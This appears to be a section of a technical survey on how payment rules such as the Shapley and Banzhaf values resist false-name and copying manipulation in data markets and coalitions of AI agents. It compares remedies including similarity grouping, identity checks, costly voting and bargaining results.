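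The leave-one-out value pays each member what the coalition would lose without it, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. A member that enters the same data under several identifiers then receives nothing, because removing any one of them leaves the coalition's value unchanged. But *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) points out that two honest sellers with identical data also receive nothing, however useful the data is. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) notes that leave-one-out has the opposite error for complementary data, where it pays more than the Shapley value. If two members earn 1 together and nothing alone, it pays each of them 1, so the payments total twice what the coalition earned.

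The Banzhaf value has a similar problem with its total. The table shows the two-member game, in which the coalition always earns 1.

| Replicas | Copier, Shapley | Copier, Banzhaf | Other member, Banzhaf | Total paid, Banzhaf | Copier, Banzhaf rescaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 4/5 |

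The first replica leaves the copier's pay unchanged and halves the other member's pay, so a copier can harm a competitor without losing money. The coalition also has to decide who keeps the unpaid money. If the members share it in proportion to their Banzhaf values, the copier receives what it would have received under the Shapley value, which removes the protection against copying.

Rescaling has the same effect on splits. When three agents each contribute 2 units to a task that needs all 6, an agent that splits into two names keeps a combined Banzhaf value of 1/4, but its combined rescaled value rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Aziz and colleagues use the rescaled version because they consider the unscaled one unsuitable for sharing resources, and they prove that splitting into two names can as much as double a player's payment under it. Burnat and Davidson also warn that a split that loses value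 before rescaling can gain value after it.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can pay out all the money, pay identical sellers equally and also remove the gain from copying. Yokoo and colleagues proved the same for splitting. A copier's second account looks just like a separate, honest seller with the same data. Removing the gain therefore requires withholding money, treating identical data unequally or finding out who controls the accounts.

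### Which rules are robust

The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are all semivalues, rules that average a member's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the group. Han and colleagues write such a rule as

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{c=0}^{|N|-1} \alpha_c\, z_i(c),$$

where $z_i(c)$ is the average amount that member $i$ adds to groups of $c$ others, and $\alpha_c$ is the weight on groups of that size. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight. The Banzhaf value favours middle sizes, because there are more such groups, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest.

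After $k$ replications, the copier's total is still a weighted sum of the original averages $z_i(c)$, but with new weights $\alpha_c^k$. Copying therefore affects the copier's pay only through the weights. Let $A_k(p)$ be the combined weight on all groups of at most $p$ others after $k$ replications. Han and colleagues prove that a semivalue is replication-robust in every game with diminishing returns and replication redundancy if and only if, for every $k$ and $p$,

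$$A_k(p) \le A_0(p).$$

Copying must not increase the combined weight on the smallest groups, where a member adds the most. If it increases the combined weight on groups of up to some size $p$, there is a game in which the member gains by copying, because it adds a lot to groups of up to that size and nothing to larger ones.

In the three-member example, one replica changes the Shapley weights from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The Shapley value fails the test because the weight on the smallest group rises. The first replica leaves the Banzhaf weights at (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and a second replica lowers them to (3/16, 3/8, 3/16). Because no Banzhaf weight rises, the Banzhaf value resists copying even without diminishing returns, as long as replicas are redundant and no member reduces a group's earnings.

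Han and colleagues also use the condition to construct a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the Shapley weights on groups that contain fewer than about half of the other members. It also leaves money unpaid. In the two-member game, one replica lowers the copier's total pay from 1/2 to 1/3 and the other member's pay from 1/2 to 1/6, so half of the earnings are unpaid.

### Tests on facilities and training data

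Han and colleagues first tested these results on a facility location game. The players are possible sites for a facility such as a hospital, and each customer uses whichever open site suits them best. A group of sites is worth the sum of the customers' benefits, so a second copy of a site adds nothing. Han and colleagues used 10 sites and 10 customers, drew each benefit at random from the whole numbers 0 to 20, and replicated one site up to 50 times. That site's Shapley total rose steadily towards what it would earn alone. Its Banzhaf total stayed the same with one replica and fell towards zero as more were added.

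They then simulated a data market in which a group's value was the accuracy of a model trained on its data. They used three datasets:

- **Covertype**, where a small neural network predicts one of seven types of forest from measurements such as elevation and slope. Five honest sellers held 1,000 records each, and the copier offered another 1,000 under up to five names.
- **CIFAR-100**, a set of small images in 100 classes. There were four honest sellers and a copier with up to three replicas. In different runs the sellers held data from all classes, from separate classes or in varying mixtures.
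- **Tiny ImageNet**, from which they took 20 classes of larger images. Three honest sellers held 2,000 images each, and the copier offered another 2,000 under up to three names.

The data roughly fitted the two assumptions. Sellers added less on average to larger groups, and a replica added almost nothing to groups so large that they had to contain another copy. The copier's share of the payments grew in every setting under the Shapley value. Han and colleagues report that the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values resisted the copying. Leave-one-out gave erratic results because it relies on a single comparison, and the results of training a model vary by chance.

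The charts for these experiments show the copier's percentage of all payments, which Han and colleagues say follows the same trend as the amount. But the two can move in opposite directions. In the two-member game, two replicas reduce the copier's Banzhaf payment from 1/2 to 3/8 but raise its share from 1/2 to 3/4, because the honest member holds the same data and loses even more. If the two members instead held unrelated datasets worth 1 each, two replicas would lower the copier's payment from 1 to 3/4 and leave the other member's at 1, so the copier's share would fall from 1/2 to 3/7. Rescaled Banzhaf payments may therefore be safe in a market where sellers hold different data, but they fail where honest sellers' data overlaps.

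### A penalty for similar data

Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value and reduce it for sellers whose data resembles other data on sale. In their marketplace, a logistics company might want to forecast demand using records of foot traffic from shops. It states how much better forecasts are worth to it, the market trains a model on the shops' data, and the shops divide what the company pays for the gain in accuracy. Each seller $m$ receives

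$$\psi_m = \phi_m \exp\Bigl(-\lambda \sum_{j \ne m} \mathrm{sim}(X_m, X_j)\Bigr),$$

where $\phi_m$ is its Shapley value and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two datasets, from 0 to 1 for identical ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that $\lambda = \log 2$ is enough to make copying unprofitable. At this setting, each identical dataset on the market halves a seller's payment.

For two honest sellers with the same data, the penalty reduces each payment from 1/2 to 1/4. If one of them adds a replica, each of the three identifiers receives 1/12, so the copier's total falls to 1/6 and the other seller's pay to 1/12. More generally, let $f(x)$ be the factor applied to a seller whose similarities to the other datasets add up to $x$. The penalty prevents gains from copying if and only if

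$$(c+1)\,f(x+c) \le f(x)$$

for every number of copies $c$. The factor has to fall at least as fast as the number of identifiers grows.

The market applies this factor whether or not anyone has copied. With ten honest sellers of identical data, it pays out only 1/512 of the revenue. If each pair of datasets instead has a similarity of 0.5, it pays out about 4%. Agarwal and colleagues regard the penalty as a useful incentive to offer unusual data, but sellers can't always control how similar their data is. For example, two shops on the same street will record much the same crowds.

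*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) compared the rules using simulated hourly output from wind farms in South Carolina. One farm bought its neighbours' data to improve its next-hour forecasts, and one neighbour copied its own data. With four replicas, the copier earned more than any other seller under a standard Shapley rule. The similarity penalty made copying unprofitable, but it also paid the copier much less than the other rules, because nearby farms get similar wind and so have similar data. The Banzhaf value left the copier's pay unchanged after one replica and reduced it after more.

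Falconer and colleagues propose a rule that pays for data according to its direct effect on the fitted model's predictions. If a copier adds random noise to a replica, the replica predicts less well than the original, so the fitted model gives it no weight and the market pays nothing for it. Other sellers' payments stay the same, which protects them from spiteful copying. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns exact, indistinguishable copies. But the method works for inputs to a linear forecasting model, and most work by agents does not take that form.

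*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) calls the similarity penalty a heuristic and proposes a market that resists copying in another way. According to Falconer and colleagues, this market requires every seller to bring its own prediction task, which many sellers do not have.

### When the copy is an agent

Unlike a second copy of a file, which contains no new information, a second instance of an agent can do another job. Suppose a client pays 1 for each completed job, and each instance can finish one job before the deadline. Two agents with different controllers earn 1 each. One controller then starts a second instance and enters it under a new name. If there are three jobs, the coalition earns 3, and all three rules pay 1 per instance. The controller receives 2 for two jobs, which is fair, and a rule that held the controller's pay at 1 would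 discourage useful work.

If there are only two jobs, the extra instance adds nothing to the coalition's earnings of 2. Replication redundancy still fails, because the controller's two instances could do both jobs without the other agent.

| Rule | Controller before | Controller after | Other agent after | Total paid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 9/4 |
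| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the Banzhaf value rewards the extra instance more than the Shapley value does, and the rewards it assigns add up to more than the coalition earned. Leave-one-out removes the gain from the extra instance, but it also gives the honest agent nothing, even if that agent did one of the two jobs.

If the new name has no second instance behind it, the controller's two names can finish only one job between them. Redundancy then holds, and the controller still receives 1 under the Banzhaf value. But the client has to know that the two names can't do two jobs at once. A data market can measure the value of any group of datasets by training a model on it. To measure the value of a group of agents, the client would have to rerun the work without the other members. This is a form of Douceur's simultaneous test, and a controller could pass it by renting a second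 instance only for the test.

A replica may also add a little, as the rereadings in Bara's experiment did. Han and colleagues consider replicas with small alterations. If each altered replica adds at most $\varepsilon$ to a group that already has another version of the agent, the copier receives at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than it would with exact replicas. In the two-member game with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a copier with one altered replica could receive up to 0.54 under the Banzhaf value, compared with 0.50 for one identifier. With nine replicas the limit is about 0.21, so making many copies still loses money. The bound is of little use when a second attempt is often valuable, as it can be when checking a proof or a program.

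A coalition could instead pay a second agent only for what it adds to the first agent's contribution. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) applies this idea to training data, using records of which data came first. In its experiment, the original data's share under the ordinary Shapley value fell to one half and then to one third as exact duplicates joined. The paper's rule left the original's share unchanged and gave the duplicates nothing. The rule can still credit altered data that improves the model. Applying it to agents would require a record of which one is the original, which doesn't exist when two companies independently rent the same model.

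## Paying groups of similar contributions instead of names

Some other rules also use records of which contribution came first to protect originals. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes the Shapley average only over joining orders in which the original arrives before its copy, so an exact copy earns nothing.

When the evidence of priority is weaker, *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the orders that put the copy first but gives them less weight. Each such order gets the weight $e^{-\beta\omega}$, where $\omega$ is the strength of the evidence and $\beta$ sets how strictly the rule applies it. If either of two identical contributions is enough to earn 1 and $\beta\omega = 2$, the copy receives about 0.12 instead of 0.5.

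Both rules need reliable records of which contribution came first. Burnat and Davidson propose a method that needs only evidence that two contributions are the same. It groups matching contributions, calculates a payment for each group and then divides that payment among the names in the group.

### What a split earns when each name has a cost

Designers of AI systems still propose paying each agent its Shapley value. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests this for coalitions whose agents come from different providers. Burnat and Davidson calculate how much splitting one agent into several can earn under such a rule.

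Suppose a coalition of $n$ members earns 1 only if all of them take part, so each receives $1/n$. One member divides its work among $k$ names, all of them necessary. There are now $n+k-1$ names with equal claims, and the splitter collects $k/(n+k-1)$. Its payment has grown by the factor

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

With two names, the factor is $2n/(n+1)$. Aziz and colleagues proved that no split into two names can gain by a larger factor in a weighted voting game.

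If names are free, another name always adds something. The gain from moving from $k$ names to $k+1$ is

$$\frac{n-1}{(n+k-1)(n+k)},$$

which shrinks as $k$ grows, so any fixed cost per name eventually stops the splitting. The table shows a coalition of five in which each extra name costs 0.06 of the prize.

| Names | Splitter's share | Gain from the last name | Cost of extra names | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
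| 1 | 0.200 | – | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.06 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.095 | 0.12 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.071 | 0.18 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 0.24 | 0.316 |

The splitter stops at four names and nets 0.32 instead of 0.20, while each honest member's share falls from 0.20 to 0.125. To deter the splitter from adding even one false name, the cost would have to be at least 0.133 of the prize. If the coalition charged that as an entry fee, the fee would take two thirds of each honest member's share.

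A fee also has to rise with the prize. If the prize grows tenfold and the fee per name stays the same, the splitter keeps adding names until it has 22 and nets 0.72 of the prize, provided it can divide its work into that many necessary parts.

### From similar items to one payment

Burnat and Davidson designed their method for markets in training data, but its steps apply to other work that a coalition can compare. The designer first chooses a unit, such as a document, a file or a batch of examples, and then tests whether each pair of units counts as the same. The test can use exact matching, records of origin, watermarks or a measure of similarity.

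A common measure is cosine similarity. Software turns each unit into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions of two embeddings, with a value of 1 meaning the same direction. The designer sets a threshold, and the test links every pair of units whose similarity reaches it. The units and links form the evidence graph. Units connected by a chain of links belong to one group, even if the two ends of the chain have little in common.

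Each group gets a representative, because ten copies in one group could otherwise count ten times when somebody trains a model on them. The representative can be a single item, a fixed number of items, or all the group's content with a fixed total weight.

The groups now take the place of the members in a new game, the quotient game. Let $C_k$ be the groups and $R(C_k)$ their representatives. Let $A$ stand for training a model on some data, and $U$ for the model's performance. A set $Q$ of groups is worth

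$$\bar v(Q) = U\Bigl(A\bigl(\textstyle\bigcup_{k \in Q} R(C_k)\bigr)\Bigr) - U(A(\emptyset)).$$

The designer calculates a value $\varphi_k$ for each group from this game, using the Shapley value or another semivalue. A name $i$ with share $a_{i,k}$ of each group $k$ receives $\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\varphi_k$.

Suppose two agents each write a report on the same company. A client pays 60 for either report and 90 for both, so each agent's Shapley value is 45. The second agent then submits a paraphrase of its own report under another name. The client still pays 90, but calculating a separate Shapley value for each name gives the second agent 50 in total and the first agent 40.

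Suppose the copier's two texts have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.60 to the first agent's report. Each group's representative keeps all of the group's content, and the names in the group share its payment equally. How the payment is divided therefore depends on the similarity threshold used to form groups.

| Threshold | Groups | Copier receives | First agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
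| 0.99 | three separate reports | 50 | 40 |
| 0.90 | the copier's two texts; the first agent's report | 45 | 45 |
| 0.50 | all three texts together | 60 | 30 |

At a threshold of 0.99, the paraphrase counts as new work, which is a false split. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 puts independent work in the same group, which is a false merge. The false merge leaves the honest agent worse off than no grouping would, because the group's pay is divided among three names and the copier holds two of them.

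### When false names gain nothing

Burnat and Davidson prove that the mechanism is exactly false-name-proof against a manipulation that meets two conditions:

- The manipulation leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged.
- Within every group, the controller's names together receive the same share that its one honest name would have received.

A controller's pay is the sum, over all groups, of its share of each group multiplied by that group's value. The first condition fixes the values and the second fixes the shares, so the total can't change. This proof works for any semivalue.

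The second condition is hard to meet when a group contains several controllers. With equal shares per name, a controller that uses $h$ names instead of one, alongside $g$ names held by others, raises its share of the group's payment from $1/(g+1)$ to $h/(g+h)$. If two honest agents submit identical work and one of them adds a second name, that agent's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it would under the ordinary Shapley value.

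The designer can instead divide a group's pay according to how many distinct items each name contributed. In the example with one large group, this would give each agent 45. But it requires a fixed rule to decide who owns an item that several names submitted. Dividing the pay by controller would also work, but the designer would have to know who the controllers are.

If the conditions fail, four terms limit how much a controller's total pay can change:

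$$|\text{change in pay}| \le A + L + D + 2K\eta.$$

- **Allocation leakage ($A$)** is the value of any extra share that the controller's names take within a group.
- **Escaped value ($L$)** is the value of the extra groups that copies form when the test fails to link them to the original.
- **Drift ($D$)** is the change in the value of the controller's original groups.
- **Estimation error ($2K\eta$)** arises because designers usually estimate group values from a sample of joining orders. $K$ is the number of groups after the manipulation, and $\eta$ is the largest error in any group's value.

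The bound applies only if the designer can match each of the controller's honest groups with a different group after the manipulation. It can also be very loose. In the example with a threshold of 0.99, the paraphrase is placed in a separate group worth 25, and the value of the original falls from 45 to 25. The bound adds the changes of 25 and 20 to get 45, but the copier gains only 5, because the loss of 20 on the original offsets most of the 25 gained from the paraphrase.

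Escaped value also depends on how many paraphrases a copier can submit. If the test misses 1% of them, a copier who submits 100 can expect one to get through.

### Tests in a simulated data market

Burnat and Davidson built a benchmark called DataMarket-Gym. In its main experiment, eight sellers each held 60 artificial examples in four classes, and the market valued data by the accuracy of a simple classifier. One seller then cheated. The table shows the manipulation gain under five payment rules, averaged over 50 runs. This gain is the cheating seller's total payment divided by what it would have been paid for behaving honestly.

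| Payment rule | Splits its data among three names | Enters exact copies under extra names | Enters slightly altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per name | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of names | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Shapley value of groups, similarity of at least 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of groups, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

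Grouping reduced the gain from copying from 1.74 to 0.96, so copying was no longer worthwhile. Records that tied each copy to its source worked equally well. But neither kind of evidence reduced the gain from a split without copies, which stayed at about 1.6.

The gains from splitting were smaller than the formula gives for members who are all necessary, because the sellers' data partly overlapped in usefulness and the market could do without some of it. Under the Shapley value of names, splitting into two, three and four names gave gains of 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78, compared with 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 from the formula for eight members. In games where every member was necessary, the measured gains matched the formula to three decimal places.

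The researchers tested the effect of wrong evidence by introducing errors into the true groups. They removed some correct links, which causes false splits, or added links between different sellers, which causes false merges. The cheat entered altered copies, and the names in a group shared its pay equally. Without any grouping, the gain was 1.71.

| Error rate | Gain with false splits only | Gain with false merges only |
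|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.89 |
| 40% | 1.13 | 2.46 |

Missing links do limited damage because a group can stay together through its other links, but a single wrong link joins two whole groups. With 20% false merges, the market would have done better without the mechanism. Dividing each group's pay by distinct contributions instead of names reduced the gain at that error rate from 1.80 to 1.38 in a separate set of runs. The errors in these tests were independent, whereas a real similarity test is likely to repeat the same mistake about sellers with similar data.

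The choice of threshold had the same effect. A threshold of 0.95 or more kept the gain at 0.96 against altered copies, but the gain rose to 1.25 at a threshold of 0.85. A threshold of 0.85 also raised the gain against a split without copies, from 1.60 to 1.84.

### Finding a threshold for images and text

Burnat and Davidson repeated the test with small images from CIFAR-10 and news articles from AG News. Four sellers held 50 items each, and the embeddings came from existing neural networks. Without grouping, altered copies gave a gain of 1.07 for images and 1.72 for text. Grouping by true owner reduced both to 1.00.

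Grouping by similarity did as well for both collections at a threshold of 0.90. For images, thresholds of 0.90 and above brought the gain to 1.00. For text, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 and above the gain was 1.78.

The difference came from the scale of the embeddings. The researchers made altered copies by adding the same amount of random noise to every embedding. The image embeddings had a length of about 28, so the noise barely changed their direction, and the copies kept a similarity of about 0.9998 to the originals. The text embeddings had a length of 1, so the noise lowered the similarity to about 0.92, and a threshold of 0.95 missed those copies.

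A designer can estimate the usable range in advance. The upper limit is the similarity that most altered copies still reach. The lower limit is the point below which chains of links start to join different sellers. These limits gave a range of 0.88 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and 0.84 to 0.92 for AG News.

The researchers then predicted a threshold range of 0.78 to 1.00 for a new image collection, STL-10, before testing it. As predicted, the gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.00 at 0.80 and above. But copying earned nothing on STL-10 even under the ordinary Shapley value, so this test only showed that the method could avoid harmful merges. The stronger evidence is from IMDB, a collection of film reviews, where grouping reduced the gain from 1.90 to 1.01, although the researchers had used that collection to tune their prediction method.

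Random noise also disguises a copy only slightly. A language model can rewrite the whole report, and the result may be less similar to the original than a noisy embedding is. Lowering the similarity threshold to catch such rewrites risks grouping honest agents together, because their answers to the same question can be very similar.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models often give nearly the same answer to open-ended questions. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the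 ideas were identified. Answers to unrelated questions typically had a similarity of only about 0.11.

A coalition whose agents all work on one question would therefore make many false merges at a threshold of 0.8. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and if 20% of those pairs exceed the threshold, the nine resulting links are enough to join all ten answers into one group. A different embedding model may need a different threshold, so a coalition has to measure how similar honest answers are before it uses similarity to divide pay.

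*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents a method for weighting posts in a news feed that doesn't rely on a single threshold. For each distance up to some maximum, the method links posts within that distance of each other, groups those with exactly the same neighbours and gives every group equal weight. It then averages each post's weight over all the distances.

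Suppose a feed has one independent post and several variants of another. Any two variants are 0.05 apart, and each is 0.40 from the independent post. If the maximum distance is 0.20, the variants count separately over a quarter of the range from 0 to 0.20 and as one group over the rest. Two variants receive a combined weight of 0.54, compared with 0.67 if every post counted equally. The variants' combined weight stays below 0.625 no matter how many somebody adds.

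This limits the gain from mass copying, but it doesn't distinguish copies from honest agreement. In a simulation by Berriaud and colleagues, six similar posts from independent users also lost weight. Their method weights posts only by distance, so a coalition that wants to pay for useful work would still have to measure each contribution's value.

### Splits that leave nothing to compare

A controller can avoid all these tests by giving each name different work. If an agent finds documents under one name and translates them under another, no item under the first name resembles an item under the second. This is why grouping by similarity did not help against the three-way split in the main experiment. To link the names, a coalition needs evidence of who controls them that does not come from the content. Burnat and Davidson suggest licence records, identity checks, patterns of behaviour and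 links between accounts.

A payment rule can also try to keep splitting from affecting pay. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies what it calls a shell company attack, in which a data owner divides its dataset among subsidiaries. Markets often treat each owner's dataset as one player. The paper proves that splitting then raises the owner's expected pay if the benefit of extra data shrinks at a slowing rate as the dataset grows.

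Lee and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each data point and pay each owner the sum of the values for its points. This resembles the rule by Yokoo and colleagues that divides payment among skills instead of agents. Lee and colleagues prove that theirs is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the usual Shapley axioms and keeps an owner's pay the same however the other owners divide their data.

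They tested the new rule on royalties for training an image generator. They trained Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands, then split Google's 30 images into sets of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Under the usual group rule, the split raised both brands' royalties so much that each earned more than Vodafone when the model drew a Vodafone logo. Under the new rule, the split left the royalties almost unchanged.

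The rule does not prevent copying, because a copied data point also receives a payment. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but call this ad hoc and describe protection against both attacks as an open problem. Burnat and Davidson propose combining the two methods by first grouping copies and then paying each owner the sum of its groups' Shapley values.

The next table shows what the first of two sellers receives under each method. Each seller holds two data points. A set of one, two, three or four different points is worth 60, 90, 105 or 112.5, respectively.

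| Rule | Honest | Splits its two points between two names | Enters a copy of one point under a second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of names | 56.25 | 60 | 63.75 |
| Sum of the Shapley values of points | 56.25 | 56.25 | 62 |
| The same sum after grouping copies | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 |

The combined method works here because the seller's points are easy to count and the test finds the copy. If copies from different owners fall into one group, the coalition still has to decide how to divide that group's pay. It also has to define the items so that a member can't create more of them, for example by splitting one report into two files.

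Much of agents' work, such as negotiating or planning, doesn't come in separate items. A coalition that pays for such work can't easily group it or add up its parts, so it depends more on knowing who controls each name.

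## Checking some identities before the shares are agreed

Asking every member of a coalition for proof of identity shows who controls each name, but it is expensive and ends the members' anonymity. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposes checking only some identities. An organiser first collects everyone's reports, such as votes or bids, and then looks for groups of reports that would be profitable if one controller had sent them all.

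### Whom to ask

Conitzer and Yokoo describe the procedure in four steps.

1. Every identifier submits its report.
2. The organiser asks some of the identifiers for real-world identifying information.
3. The organiser removes every identifier that stays silent.
4. If anyone was silent, the organiser starts again with the remaining reports. Otherwise it counts the votes or awards the items.

A controller with several names can answer an identity check for only one of them, because the organiser would notice the same identity appearing twice. The organiser can't tell who is behind a name that doesn't answer, so it can only remove the name, not punish anyone.

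A set of two or more reports "requires verification" if one controller could have sent exactly those reports and would gain by doing so instead of using one name. The procedure removes the incentive to use false names if and only if the organiser checks at least two identifiers in every such set. If it checks only one, the controller passes that check and keeps the gain. If it checks two, the controller loses a name and the organiser starts again, so no profitable set remains at the end.

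Suppose option A beats option B by 60 votes to 45. If one controller cast 15 of A's votes, the extra votes didn't change the result, because A would still have won 46 to 45 if the controller had voted once. If it cast 16, they did change the result, because A would otherwise have tied. The organiser therefore asks 46 of A's voters, one more than B's total, and none of B's. Only 14 of A's voters are left unasked, so any group of 16 includes at least two who are checked. If 20 of the 46 don't answer, A falls to 40 votes and B leads with 45, so the organiser asks 41 of B's voters. A vote of 90 to 15 would need only 16 checks.

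Conitzer and Yokoo's other example is an auction of two items in which each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. One bidder offers $100 for the pair. Another values the pair at $80 and would lose with an honest bid, so it bids $80 for each item under separate names. Together these two bids beat the $100 bid. Each name is charged $20, because $20 plus the other name's $80 would have been enough to win, so the false-name bidder gets both items for $40. If the organiser requests identification for both names, at least one request goes unanswered, and the remaining $80 bid loses to the $100 bid.

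The method saves no checks in a coalition that splits its reward equally. A controller with $k$ of the $n$ names receives $k/n$ of the reward, but would receive $1/(n-k+1)$ if it used only one. The first share is larger whenever the controller holds at least two names but not all of them. With three or more names in the coalition, the organiser therefore has to verify every pair, which means asking everyone.

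The organiser can skip some identity checks when an agent would lose money by splitting itself into certain sets of names. Suppose a task needs 5 units of a resource, four names offer 2, 2, 1 and 1 units, and the coalition pays each name its Shapley value.

| Names that might share a controller | Share under one name | Share under separate names | Requires verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | no |
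| 2 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | no |
| 2 and 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | yes |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 7/12 | yes |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1 | 11/12 | no |

The organiser has to ask both 2-unit names and one of the 1-unit names, so it saves one check out of four.

The method assumes that each controller has only one identity to show. Conitzer and Yokoo treat borrowing a friend's real identity as collusion and using a stolen one as theft, and leave both to other remedies. A controller who owns two registered companies could also pass the check under two names without lying, if the organiser accepts company papers.

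### When an extra name costs something

If names are free and nobody checks them, the best false-name-proof rule for voting between two options picks the unanimous choice if there is one. Otherwise it flips a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each extra vote costs $c$, where a voter values getting its preferred option at 1. If A has $x_A$ votes and B has $x_B$, with A level or ahead and both above zero, their rule chooses A with probability

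$$\min\bigl\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\bigr\}.$$

An extra vote raises a voter's chance of success by at most $c$, which is no more than the vote costs. With $c = 0.15$, a result of 5 to 3 gives A an 80% chance of winning, and a lead of four votes makes A certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other false-name-proof rule that treats the options alike and never makes voting harmful comes closer to majority rule. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, so the chance of choosing the majority's option approaches 1.

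This result depends on voters paying for their own false names. If the vote is tied at 2 to 2, A's two supporters can agree to add one false vote each. A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each supporter gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Under a rule that also resists such agreements, each vote must change A's chance by less, and at 5 to 3 A has only about a 59% chance. In very large votes with $c = 0.1$ and between a third and two thirds of voters favouring A, this rule chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time.

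The cost of later names also matters. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) lets the cost rise or fall with each further name. If it rises, the cost of the second name sets the size of every step. If it falls, the rule has to give the leading option a smaller advantage. Suppose a second name costs 0.15 and each later one only 0.01, as might happen once somebody has written software to register them. A result of 5 to 3 then gives A a 52% chance instead of 80%.

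*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows how an organiser can overestimate these costs. Suppose a phone number costs 1 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs 0.1 to set up. Five accounts then cost 1.5, rather than the 5.5 they would cost with a separate number for each, and the second account costs only 0.1. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstated the real cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number can correct this without charging more to honest users who need only one.

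A cost that deters false names in a large market may be too low in a small coalition. According to *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a controller's influence on prices grows with its share of all identities. One extra name hardly changes that share among a thousand traders, but in a coalition of three it can raise a member's share from a third to a half.

An organiser who can limit false names but not prevent them can still estimate whether they changed the result. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) proposes a statistical test for this and a way to compare defences such as CAPTCHAs.

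### Admission and checking

Suppose four agents, apparently from four companies, negotiate how to divide 100. The coalition decides at admission which names may take part. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and linking every agent visibly to the person or organisation it acts for. Checking at admission stops a duplicate before it can influence anyone, but the coalition has to check every applicant, including those whose names would never affect the shares.

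The check also has to cover who controls each agent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that meet online, each agent signs a random number to prove that it holds its private key. Two identities can both pass even if one company holds both keys. The protocol also lets a parent agent create child identities, so a coalition would have to find out whether two members have the same parent.

If the coalition waits until it has seen the members' proposals, as Conitzer suggests, it can choose whom to check. In a vote or an auction, the organiser can remove a false name's influence by recalculating the result from the remaining reports. But in a negotiation, the other members may already have made concessions to the false name. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, also warns that language-model agents may be susceptible to anchoring, in which an early figure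 pulls later offers towards it. After removing a duplicate, the coalition should therefore cancel all offers and restart the agents without any record of the earlier round.

### Why bargaining favours extra parties

Under the Shapley value, one of two indispensable agents gains by splitting in two. When parties with equal bargaining power must all agree on how to divide 100, an agent facing one other party can also gain this way, raising its total from 50 to 66.7 by appearing as two.

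The economist John Harsanyi described the reverse case in 1977. Three separate parties receive 33.3 each, but if two of them bargain as one, the pair and the third party receive 50 each, which leaves 25 for each partner. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, because bargaining jointly makes the partners weaker. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives the general formula. When $p$ groups divide 1 in this way, each member of a group of size $c$ receives $1/(pc)$.

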